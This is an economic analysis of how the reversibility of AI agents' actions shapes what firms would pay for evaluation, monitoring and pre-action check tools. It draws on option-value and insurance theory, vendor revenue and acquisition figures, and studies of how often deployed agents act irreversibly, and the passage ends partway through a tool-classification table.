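# How irreversibility of AI actions changes the demand for assurance tools

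## What a retry costs and what an assurance tool is worth

An AI agent uses software tools to act, whereas a chatbot only produces text. An agent can read files, run code, send emails and move money, and each request it makes to a piece of software is a tool call. Companies that hand work to agents can buy assurance tools, which are products that give evidence about whether an AI system will behave, or is behaving, as its owners intend. An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's, which could lead customers to pay more for assurance. Whether they do is an empirical question. Fairly simple arithmetic can show what they would pay if they weighed costs against losses, and it is not obvious that they would pay more.

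Suppose a model drafts a letter and gets one digit of a supplier's account number wrong. Someone reading the draft notices and asks for another version, losing perhaps fifty cents' worth of time. The same mistake in a bank transfer would send $2,000 to a stranger.

Throwing away the draft and producing another is a retry, which is possible only while nothing outside the system has changed. The transfer has changed something outside, so the next question is whether anyone can undo it. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state in full with negligible effort, as with a file in the wrong folder. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but someone can make good the damage at a known cost, for example with a refund. It is irreversible if nobody can undo it or make good the damage in the time that matters. The recovery window is the time during which reversal or compensation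 remains possible. The residual loss is the damage that remains after every available correction.

Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on how soon someone finds it. If a bank will recall a mistaken transfer for 24 hours, the same mistake is compensable for a firm that reconciles its accounts every evening but usually irreversible for one that reconciles them monthly. Reversibility is also separate from the size of the stakes. A company can send a million dollars to the wrong one of its own accounts and move it back that afternoon, while an email that reveals a minor confidence can't be taken back once someone has read it.

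Assurance tools come in three kinds. Evaluation means testing a system on prepared cases, usually before deployment. Monitoring means recording and checking what the system does while in use; the recording part is called observability. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Any of these can inform a pre-action check, which is an automated or human test that an action must pass before it takes effect. A product that only records, however quickly, cannot serve as a pre-action check.

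### The value of a check, per action

A customer's willingness to pay is the most that customer would give for a product, as purchases or experiments show it. For a pre-action check the natural starting point is the loss it prevents:

*net value per action = (error rate × catch rate × residual loss avoided) − cost of reviewing alarms − price of the tool*

Suppose the agent errs in 2% of its actions and the check catches 80% of those errors. The check also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct actions, and a person spends $3 worth of time reviewing each alarm. The check flags 1.6% of all actions correctly (80% of 2%) and 4.9% wrongly (5% of 98%), so about three in four alarms are false. Reviewing the flagged 6.5% costs about $0.20 per action, averaged over all the agent's actions.

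| Action | Residual loss per error | Gross value of the check | Alarm review | Net value before the tool's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft that costs $0.50 to redo | $0.50 | $0.008 | $0.20 | −$0.19 |
| $2,000 payment, 95% recoverable | $100 | $1.60 | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| $2,000 payment, nothing recoverable | $2,000 | $32.00 | $0.20 | $31.80 |

Checking the draft loses money even if the tool is free. The $0.008 figure is generous, because someone has to redo a faulty draft whether a tool or a reader catches it. At these rates, the check covers the cost of reviewing its alarms only when the residual loss exceeds about $12.

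Recoverability also affects how a buyer should set the tool, so two customers with the same agent and the same size of payment may need different products. Suppose a stricter setting catches 95% of errors but raises false alarms on 20% of good actions, which brings the cost of reviewing alarms to about $0.65 per action. On the irrecoverable payment, the stricter setting has a net value of about $37.40, compared with $31.80 for the looser one, but on the recoverable payment it is worth less, $1.25 compared with $1.40.

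A $100 payment that nobody can recover leaves the same residual loss as a $2,000 payment that is 95% recoverable, so the check is worth $1.60 in both cases. We therefore cannot tell from spending on pre-action checks alone whether a buyer worries about irreversibility or just about large sums.

### Alerts that come after the act

The two payments do differ in how much an alert is worth after the money is sent. The 95% recovery in the table assumes that someone notices every error within the recovery window. If only half the errors are noticed in time, the average residual loss on the "recoverable" payment is $1,050, and the pre-action check is worth $16.80, about ten times as much as before.

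Now suppose nobody would notice the misdirected payments without a monitoring product, which flags 80% of them while the bank can still recover 95% of the money. The product saves an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × $1,900, or $30.40 per payment. If the bank could not recover any of the money, an equally fast alert would save nothing on that payment.

An alert after an irreversible act can still stop the agent from repeating the error. This is worth a great deal if the agent has stored the wrong account number and is about to use it on 200 more invoices, but much less if each error is a one-off. The alert and its record can also serve as evidence in a dispute with the bank, in an insurance claim or in finding the fault. Neither use depends on getting the original money back, and together they might be reason enough for a firm to buy thorough logging for irreversible work.

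So irreversibility should change which tools a customer buys as well as how much the customer spends. It makes products that only report what an agent did less valuable, and raises the value of products that can block actions and of evaluation, which can lower the error rate before the agent acts. Interpretability serves as a pre-action check when a reading of the model's internal state stops it from deleting a database, but as evidence when it explains the deletion afterward.

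### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists studied this problem in land-use decisions long before software agents existed. Damming a valley is hard to undo, while waiting keeps the choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, argued that this asymmetry gives waiting a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses.

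Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. There are two periods. In each the owner of a tract of land can develop it or preserve it, and development is permanent. Nobody knows in the first period what the land will be worth in the second, either developed or wild, but the uncertainty resolves when the second period begins. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed and 0 for wild, and E for an expected value. Then:

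*value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]*

*value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]*

An owner who waits picks the better use after learning which it is, so the maximum is inside the expectation. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average picks the use that looks better today and sticks to it, so the maximum is outside: max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. The average of the best outcomes is never less than the best of the averages (a case of Jensen's inequality), and the difference is the option value. Option value arises whenever one choice closes off the other and more information is coming, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

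Business investment has the same structure, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800, which its owner can never get back, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The flexibility to wait is therefore worth $86, and the investor should wait even though building now has an expected profit of $300.

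Waiting has value in the example only because the investment is irreversible and the owner learns something during the year. If the owner could sell the factory back at cost, nothing would be lost by building today. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the general point that uncertainty does not affect timing when investment is reversible. Someone asking a chatbot for a draft is in this position. And if the owner learned nothing during the year, waiting would gain nothing either, as Fisher stresses. Similarly, a ten-minute hold on every payment an agent sends has no value unless someone or something uses the time to find out whether the payment is right. The hold provides the time for that check, so a vendor who sells only one of the two is selling an incomplete product.

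How long to wait depends on the cost of delay. In Bernanke's (1980) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm commits only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to delay or when delay is expensive. Checking an agent's action often takes seconds, whereas a factory owner waits a year, and the shorter delay favours checking. But some agents' work is valuable because it is fast, and delaying it could lose more value than it saves.

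How far the theory carries over is not settled. Fisher considers the environmental and investment versions formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the Arrow-Fisher value, which is the value of learning given that one has waited, from the Dixit-Pindyck value, which is the net value of waiting. A buyer of assurance cares about the net value, because slow approvals annoy people and hold up work. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree, as it is when a company can let an agent spend $50 but not $5,000. There is some evidence that firms follow the theory. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared it with the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines and found a good fit for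 both the size and the timing of investments. That result may not carry over to software budgets, because mine owners know far more about the spread of copper prices than most companies know about their agents' error rates.

### Preventing a loss, shrinking it or insuring it

A check before the act is only one way of dealing with a possible loss. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, 1972) describes three. Self-protection makes the loss less likely. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens. Market insurance leaves the loss unchanged and pays money afterwards. For an AI agent, evaluation and pre-action checks are self-protection. Backups, spending caps, undo systems and monitors that detect errors while the recovery window is open are self-insurance.

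Pre-action checks and undo systems compete with one another. In the table above, the value of a check falls from $32 to $1.60 solely because the firm can get 95% of its money back. A cheap and reliable undo system would therefore eliminate most of the market for pre-action checks on the actions it covers. Perhaps the most direct effect of irreversibility on demand is that vendors of checks do best where nobody has built an undo system.

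Insurance could raise or lower the demand for assurance tools for AI agents, depending on how insurers come to price agents' losses. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) restates the 1972 results. Market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, since a firm whose policy covers its losses has less reason to pay for shrinking them. Market insurance and self-protection can be complements, even though one might expect an insured firm to get careless, because precautions can lower the premium. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012), excerpted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, argues that the relation depends on whether insurers monitor their customers' precautions and reward them with lower premiums. It considers this unlikely for ordinary health insurance. It also points out that if a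 person's own precautions work well enough, the best choice may be to buy no insurance.

*The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) extends the 1972 theory to "irreplaceable commodities" such as good health, a family photograph, or the life of a child. It shows that a rational, risk-averse person will typically insure them less than fully, even at an actuarially fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected payout. Insurance moves money from the outcome in which the person keeps the thing to the outcome in which they lose it, and a sensible buyer moves money only until an extra dollar is equally useful in both. Losing a child, though a calamity, does not make a dollar much more useful. By the same reasoning, households insure an earner's life for roughly the income they would lose.

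Where an agent can injure someone, insurance is therefore a poor substitute for prevention, at least for the injured person. The company that runs the agent may see it differently, because to the company an injury can simply mean damages, which it can insure against. The theory is about people who lose something they value, so it will predict a firm's purchases only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the firm bear the loss.

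Cook and Graham also mention an example of Richard Zeckhauser's that shows a limit of the value formula, which counts only average losses. A community without fire insurance finds it worthwhile to spend $12,000 a year renting a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year, because the fire would ruin a single household, while the rent is a small expense for each household when shared. Similarly, a small company facing an irreversible loss that could close it, and that no insurer will cover, might reasonably pay more for a check than the formula would justify.

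### Scarce checkers

Everything so far takes the price of checking as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this price is about to become the main constraint on the use of AI. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of having a machine do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of having a person verify the result is

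*cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ experience*

where feedback latency is the time before the truth about an outcome shows itself. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds; a venture capital investment can take years to go bad. Catalini and colleagues count all of that time as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour on the review, on the grounds that the expert remains answerable until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost by letting a person foresee what others would have to wait for.

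On this account, a task is safe to hand over when automating it costs less than a human wage and verifying it costs less than the firm's verification budget. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. As machines improve, more tasks fall into that group. Meanwhile, the supply of good checkers shrinks, because people become experts by doing the routine work that machines are taking over. On this view, verification grows more valuable as execution gets cheaper, and tools that let one expert oversee more work should sell.

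The argument rests on strong assumptions. The core model takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, so it has no market in which a shortage of checkers draws in more of them. Much of the scarcity also follows from how verification is defined. When a form of checking becomes fully measurable, such as running a unit test on code, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so "verification" covers only what machines cannot yet do. Much of what assurance companies sell is automated checking, which counts as execution and is therefore abundant. The prediction of scarcity applies to their products only to the extent that they make human reviewers faster or reveal errors sooner.

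Catalini and colleagues worry most about software that checks software. An AI checker gets cheaper with computing power, just as the agent does, so a firm can seem to solve its verification problem all at once. But if the checker and the agent share blind spots, the checker will miss the very errors the agent is prone to make, and the firm will wrongly believe it is protected. The model represents this effect with a correlation penalty, which the paper assumes to be large and does not estimate. In the value formula, shared blind spots lower the catch rate. Suppose a check finds 80% of the errors that testers plant but only 40% of those the agent makes by itself. On the irrecoverable payment, its true gross value is $16, while the 80% rate in the sales material implies $32. The firm would discover the shortfall through its losses, and could recover most of them if the payment were recoverable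 but none if it were irreversible.

The verification equation has no term for whether an error can be undone, and latency does not measure it. When an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, the error is apparent within seconds but the data are lost, while a flawed pricing rule might go unnoticed for a year and then take an hour to correct, with refunds. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray's account of the paper for MIT Sloan, reports that use of AI has clustered where people can check the results quickly, such as summaries, images and code. Those tasks are mostly easy to retry as well, so the ease of undoing errors explains this pattern of early adoption about as well as the ease of checking does.

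### Buying nothing

A company that fears an irreversible mistake can also bar the agent from taking the action. The value formula leaves out this option because it assumes the agent will act whether or not anyone checks. Dropping that assumption changes the prediction considerably.

In the example of the irrecoverable $2,000 payment, suppose the agent saves the company $20 on each payment it gets right, compared with a clerk who, for simplicity, never errs. Without a check, delegating to the agent saves an average of $19.60 per payment (98% of $20) but loses $40 (2% of $2,000), so the company would keep the clerk. With the check, errors slip through in only 0.4% of payments, the expected loss falls to $8, and delegation comes out $11.60 ahead. The company would therefore pay at most $11.60 per payment for the check, minus the cost of reviewing alarms. The $32 in the table was too high because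 it counts losses that the company would have avoided by keeping the clerk.

As the residual loss rises, the company will pay more for the check, but only up to a point. In this example, the amount peaks at about $15.70, when an error costs $980. Above that, the company would not delegate without the check, and each further dollar of possible loss makes even checked delegation less attractive. When an error costs about $4,900, the check is worth nothing to the company, which leaves the payments with the clerk. A better check, one that caught 95% of errors, would keep some value until an error cost $19,600.

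This competes with the idea that irreversibility raises demand for assurance, though both can be true for losses of different sizes. It also makes weak sales of assurance tools hard to interpret. A company that buys no checks for a class of irreversible actions may see no danger in them, or it may see so much danger that it has never let an agent take them. We can therefore learn as much from how often deployed agents take irreversible actions as from how much their owners spend on checks.

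Strong sales are also hard to interpret. Irreversible actions tend to be large, and the formula gives the same value to a big loss that is mostly recoverable and a small one that is not. Irreversible actions are also common in medicine, law and finance, where rules may require a check regardless of its value. A firm under such a rule will buy a tool even if the formula scores it below zero. Demand also depends on liability. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm's verification budget rises with the share of the harm it has to pay for. As that share approaches zero, the budget falls to the lowest feasible level, however permanent the harm. For example, a bank may check recoverable payments closely because the law makes it refund its customers, while a company whose agent does lasting damage to strangers may check nothing.

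The most telling comparison would change only the chance of recovery and keep the size of the loss, the rules and the liability the same. One could come close by comparing a company's spending on checks before and after its database provider adds a way to restore deleted data. Where nobody has recorded such a change, the next best evidence comes from pairs of actions that involve similar sums and fall under similar laws but differ in whether they can be undone.

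## Evaluation software for chat and drafting, where a retry is cheap

If checking is less worthwhile when users can easily retry, software that tests chatbots and writing tools should sell badly, and for a while it did. The Information reported in 2025 that companies had been slow to buy from startups that evaluate AI output, even though investors liked those startups. Its clearest figure came from two people who knew the finances of Weights & Biases, which mostly sells software to people who train models. By December 2024, the company had $50 million in annual recurring revenue, but only 2% of that, about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for testing and monitoring applications built on language models, which had been on sale for less than a year. Annual recurring revenue is typically the latest month's subscription revenue times twelve, and Palazzolo points out in *AI Startups' Revenue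 Disclosures Get Worse* that this makes revenue look bigger than it is.

That figure is now two years old. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, bought Weights & Biases in May 2025. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* treats the whole business as one segment, so the accounts do not show what Weave has earned since. Weights & Biases' *Pricing that works for everyone* lists a free plan with 1 GB of Weave data a month. For companies with fewer than 50 employees, a paid plan starts at $60 a month for 1.5 GB, and each further megabyte costs $0.10. Larger companies negotiate their prices. AWS Marketplace's *Weights & Biases AI Development Platform for AWS* lists a one-year commitment to 10 GB of Weave at $25,000. Forty such contracts would bring in $1 million, and Weights & Biases has more than 1,300 customers across all its products.

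These prices depend on how much data a customer logs, not on the stakes. A chat exchange might take up 10 kilobytes, which would cost a tenth of a cent at the $0.10 rate. Ankur Goyal, who runs Braintrust, a competitor of Weave, says in *Braintrust's series B* (2026) that an agent's record often runs to hundreds of megabytes per interaction. At the same rate, 200 megabytes would cost $20, whether the agent was summarising articles or sending money abroad. List prices like these therefore can't show whether customers would pay a premium when actions are irreversible.

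### Who was paying in 2026

Other vendors have more customers than Weave seems to have had. Langfuse makes open-source software for recording and evaluating what language-model applications do. It had more than 2,000 paying customers when the database company ClickHouse bought it in January 2026, according to *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), an announcement by Langfuse's law firm, Orrick. LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern agents on its product LangSmith, as reported in TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*, though some may pay nothing.

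The largest evaluation revenue recorded in this report comes from judging chat, which counts against the idea that easy retries reduce demand. On Arena, a public website, people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The company sells detailed analyses of these votes to AI developers and other businesses. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company's own press release, put sales at an annual rate of $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after the service began. By June 2026 the rate was $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use and have not committed to continue, so this revenue is less secure than subscription revenue. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that a similar company, Design Arena, had reached $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from leading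 AI developers.

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can easily ask again. The developer has more at stake because it chooses one model to serve to millions of people, some of whom will move to a competitor if the answers are poor. Some spending on evaluation is also not for assurance. Arena's chief executive says the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human ratings for training, which suggests that customers buy its data partly to improve their models.

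The same reasoning applies to smaller companies. Suppose a writing tool produces a million drafts a month, and testing helps its maker cut the error rate from 2% to 1%. At 50 cents a retry, that saves $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, more than double the $25,000 list price. With 10,000 drafts a month, the saving is only $50 a month, and even the $60 plan isn't worth buying. The cost of reviewing alarms made checking each draft a loss under the value formula. Evaluation avoids that cost because one correction to the system improves every later draft. Cheap retries therefore greatly weaken the case for checking drafts one by one, but do much less to weaken the case for testing a product with many users. However, the saving goes to the users, so the maker will pay for evaluation only if better drafts bring in or keep customers.

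### Why valuations and takeovers are weak evidence

The prices investors and acquirers have paid for these companies are easier to find than the companies' revenue from customers. Axios (2026) reported that Braintrust raised $80 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $800 million. SiliconANGLE's *Braintrust lands $80M funding round to become the observability layer for AI* (2026) names Notion, Dropbox and Cloudflare among dozens of customers but gives no revenue figure. Investors paid $80 million for about a tenth of the company, and the valuation applies the same price to the whole company. They bought a share of future profits, which could be large even if present sales are small.

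Takeovers are also hard to interpret. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software simulates attacks on AI applications to find their weaknesses, but did not disclose the terms. *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* (Kovacs) gives a reported valuation of $86 million from July 2025. In August 2026 Dynatrace, which sells general monitoring software, agreed to pay $915 million for Arize, according to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026). *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported the deal's completion in October. Dynatrace justified the price partly by forecasting that AI observability will be a market of more than $10 billion by 2030, but this is weak evidence because the company was defending its own purchase.

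CoreWeave's accounts are the most informative because they break down the purchase price. CoreWeave paid $1,029 million for Weights & Biases, about 90% of it in CoreWeave shares. It valued the customer relationships at $36 million and the technology at $162 million. It recorded $793 million as goodwill, the part of the price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. CoreWeave attributes the goodwill mainly to the staff and to the expected benefits of combining the two companies' technology. Weights & Biases' financial results were "not material" to CoreWeave's own. Customers' demand for evaluation can explain only a small part of this price.

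CoreWeave could also earn the money back by selling cloud services to Weights & Biases customers. Its chief executive said these customers had signed cloud contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the second half of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. The prospect of such contracts could justify paying a billion dollars for a company whose evaluation product very few customers bought.

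### Other reasons for slow sales

The ease of retrying is one explanation for Weave's poor start, but there are at least four others, some with better evidence.

Much of this software is free. Langfuse's core features are available at no charge under an open-source licence, and companies can run them on their own servers at full scale, as ClickHouse (2026) confirmed when it bought the firm. Orrick counts more than 26 million installations a month of Langfuse's developer kit. Automated systems repeatedly reinstall the same package, so there are far fewer users than installations, but only about 2,000 customers pay, so most users very probably don't. The popularity of free tools also counts against the simple explanation that developers see no point in examining AI output when they can easily retry, since such developers would not bother to install even a free tool.

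Arize, too, gives away one product, Phoenix, and sells another, AX. Arize AI's *Arize AX or Arize Phoenix* (2026) advises customers to choose based on who will operate the system, what has to run continuously and whether they need managed workflows. If customers follow that advice, those who buy AX are mostly paying to avoid running the software themselves, and may face no worse errors than those who use Phoenix for free.

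Many companies build their own tests. Goyal did so at Impira and again at Figma before founding Braintrust. Cleanlab's survey *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that most companies with agents in use relied on methods they had built themselves, and that fewer used outside products. It also found that fewer than a third of teams were satisfied with their monitoring and safeguards, a finding in which Cleanlab has an interest because it sells software for making AI more reliable. An engineer who spends two months a year on in-house testing may well cost as much as the $25,000 Weave contract, but that spending doesn't appear in any vendor's revenue.

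Bundling also hides spending on evaluation software. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's testing into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI "coworkers". Customers who value the testing will then pay for it through their platform contracts, and nobody outside OpenAI will be able to tell how much of the price is for testing.

Finally, there was not much to monitor in 2024. Even in August 2025, only 95 of the 1,837 people who answered Cleanlab's survey had agents in live use. If low deployment was holding sales back, they should have risen as more companies put agents to work, even where the agents' actions were easy to retry. There are signs of this in The Information's *Why Revenue Is Hopping at Data Observability Startups*, which describes a windfall from the adoption of agents at companies such as ClickHouse, whose recurring revenue has passed $350 million. But irreversibility could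 explain that growth too, because agents take more actions that cannot be undone. ClickHouse is also mainly a database company, so its revenue is weak evidence of demand for evaluation software.

Free software and immature deployment could together explain Weave's $1 million, even if easy retries had no effect. Separating these explanations would require a vendor's sales broken down by what its customers' AI systems do. The closest evidence is Cleanlab's survey, in which 42% of regulated companies planned to add approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of the others. Regulated companies probably do take more actions that are hard to undo, but their regulators may require approvals anyway, and the companies may not buy what they plan to. ClickHouse similarly argues that poor output gives a consumer a bad experience but carries much higher stakes in financial and legal work. That is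 plausible, but it is a sales pitch, and ClickHouse gives no sales figures for either group.

### Noticing the error

A retry is cheap, but someone first has to notice that the draft is wrong. Suppose a reader whose time costs $30 an hour spends three minutes on each draft, and two drafts in a hundred contain an error. Reading all hundred costs $150, and redoing the two bad ones costs $1. If nobody reads the drafts, the errors stay in them when they are used. For example, an invented citation in a legal brief is easy to remove until a lawyer files the brief.

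Most of the effort in a retry goes into checking the output beforehand. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much output a person would have to check in everyday document work at financial firms. The study used six tasks, including extracting fields from fund documents, reconciling balances and summarising long filings. Four models did each task under three kinds of instructions, which gave 72 combinations. The study ran each combination three times and scored 5,093 items in total. For four of the tasks, a script generated the documents from known answers, so the scoring needed no human judgment. The other two used real public filings.

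A single successful demonstration was a poor guide to whether a tool was fit for regular use. In 57 of the 72 combinations, the tool got a case entirely right in one run, but only 32 met the study's standard for regular use. That standard required 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, the same answer to the same input, citations that appear in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

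Ahuja then asked how many items a reviewer could skip while keeping errors below 1%. The reviewer checks the items the tool is least confident about and leaves the rest. The study set the confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, just as a company would have to apply its cut-off to new work.

| Instructions to the tool | Accuracy | Share a person must review | Combinations within the 1% error limit | Response time |
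|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cite sources and state confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also reread and correct the output | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The share in the top row is 100% because a tool that states no confidence gives the reviewer no reason to skip anything. Asking for sources and confidence halves the reviewer's work without making the tool more accurate. Ahuja describes rereading as the only setup that breaks the error limit, but by the study's own counts the setup without rereading also broke it, in three of 20 combinations. The 44% for rereading is suspicious for another reason. Ahuja calculated that a reviewer who knew in advance where the errors were would still have to check at least 47% with this setup. A real reviewer can hardly do better than that, so the extra saving presumably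 comes from letting too many errors through.

These are shares of output, and the study did not measure the cost of checking an item relative to producing it, which matters a good deal. If a task takes $10 of a clerk's time by hand and checking the AI's version costs $2, reviewing everything still saves $8, and skipping half the reviews saves only about $1 more. If checking costs $9, as it might when the reviewer has to redo the reasoning, full review saves just $1, and skipping half saves about $4.60 more. Ahuja makes the general point that a tool can pay for itself under full review only where checking is much cheaper than doing the work.

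The results on real filings are the most relevant to drafting, and they are discouraging. When models summarised a long filing, their stated confidence barely distinguished right statements from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A reader would have had to check nearly everything. The study is small, and one researcher did it and found an error in the answer key along the way, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

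The cheapest improvement in the table also required no product, only a change in the instructions that added about two seconds. A company would still need a sample of its own work with known answers to set the cut-off, and a vendor could sell help with that. But a company that has such a sample can do the rest itself, which is another reason vendors' revenue may understate how much evaluation goes on.

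### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

A company's purchases depend on budgets, bundles and rules as well as on what the buyer thinks a tool is worth. An experiment can remove most of those other influences. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults bid real money to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Participants were randomly assigned to see it fail on one, three or five of them, with the failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

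Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Participants therefore did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a good deal.

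The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both differences were statistically significant. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to deter people more.

Bids were only $0.06 lower after five errors than after one. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.20 less, going from $0.45 to $0.25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so those who saw it do well may have doubted that they could get the same results.

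With a $0.50 reward, the experiment can show that people pay less for a tool after watching it fail, and roughly how much less when little is at stake. It can't show what anyone would pay for assurance, because participants could bid only to use the tool. Nor can it show how a company would treat a loss of $50,000. Participants did not see their results until the end, so they could not retry, and they lost what they had paid for a failed attempt. Every failure was therefore a tiny irreversible loss, and the experiment has no reversible losses to compare it with.

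A small change to the design would directly measure how much more people pay for assurance when they can't get their money back. The experimenters could refund failed attempts for one group but not the other, and sell both groups a perfect check that tells them beforehand whether the tool will succeed. A participant who bids $0.27 implicitly expects the tool to succeed 54% of the time. If the price is $0.25 and there are no refunds, paying for the attempt gains them 2 cents on average. With the check, they would pay only when the tool would succeed and gain 13.5 cents on average, so the check is worth 11.5 cents to them. With refunds, they would gain the same 13.5 cents without the check, so it would be worth nothing.

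## How often deployed agents act irreversibly, and how firms limit it

If agents rarely act irreversibly, their owners have less need for checks on irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best estimate of how often they do. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

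These figures reflect how the calls appeared to Claude, which classified each one using the call itself, the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the customers' data, but they tested the classifications on internal data where they could. They found that Claude often classified calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the 80% and 73% are probably too high. The 0.8% is so small that even rare errors could distort it. If Claude mislabelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.8%.

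Other limits could make irreversible actions look rarer or more common than they are. Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so agents that make many calls count for more. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files repeatedly. A sample of agents or companies might well contain more irreversible work. But Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests, so some of the trades and messages in the sample may have been tests. A person may also have reviewed some of them at a later stage that Anthropic could not see. Agents built on other companies' models may also behave differently.

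The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, so the share may have risen since. Anthropic planned to extend the analysis, but its next study of agents, in June 2026, instead covered who makes the decisions in coding sessions and how often the sessions succeed. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked public tools written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, and most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. The trend is towards agents that act, but not necessarily irreversibly.

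### From single calls to whole runs

Even 0.8% adds up when an agent makes many calls. If every call had the same chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, then for a run of *n* calls:

*chance of at least one irreversible call = 1 − 0.992ⁿ*

For 10 calls the chance is about 8%, and for 100 calls it is 55%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, takes an average of around 10 actions per user instruction, and more than 100 for some instructions.

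In practice the calls are not independent. An agent that answers customers' emails sends one in nearly every run, while an agent that summarises documents never sends any. At a rate of 0.8%, 100 runs of 100 calls each contain 80 irreversible calls. If all 80 are emails sent by four customer-service runs, 4% of runs contain an irreversible call. If they are instead the final steps of 80 different runs, such as publishing the result, 80% of runs contain one. Anthropic could not reliably link API calls into runs, so its data fit both patterns equally well.

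Demand for pre-action checks depends on which pattern is right. In the first case, the owners of a few agents have a strong reason to buy a check and everyone else has almost none. In the second, most owners need one, but only for a single predictable step, where asking a person may be simple enough.

### Tools that could act irreversibly

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies tools instead of calls. As of November 2026, its registry sorts 536 tools on 20 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) into five classes.

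| Class | What it means | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Whoever runs the agent can put back the earlier state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
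| Irreversible | Information has reached outsiders, or something is destroyed for good | 115 | 21.5% |

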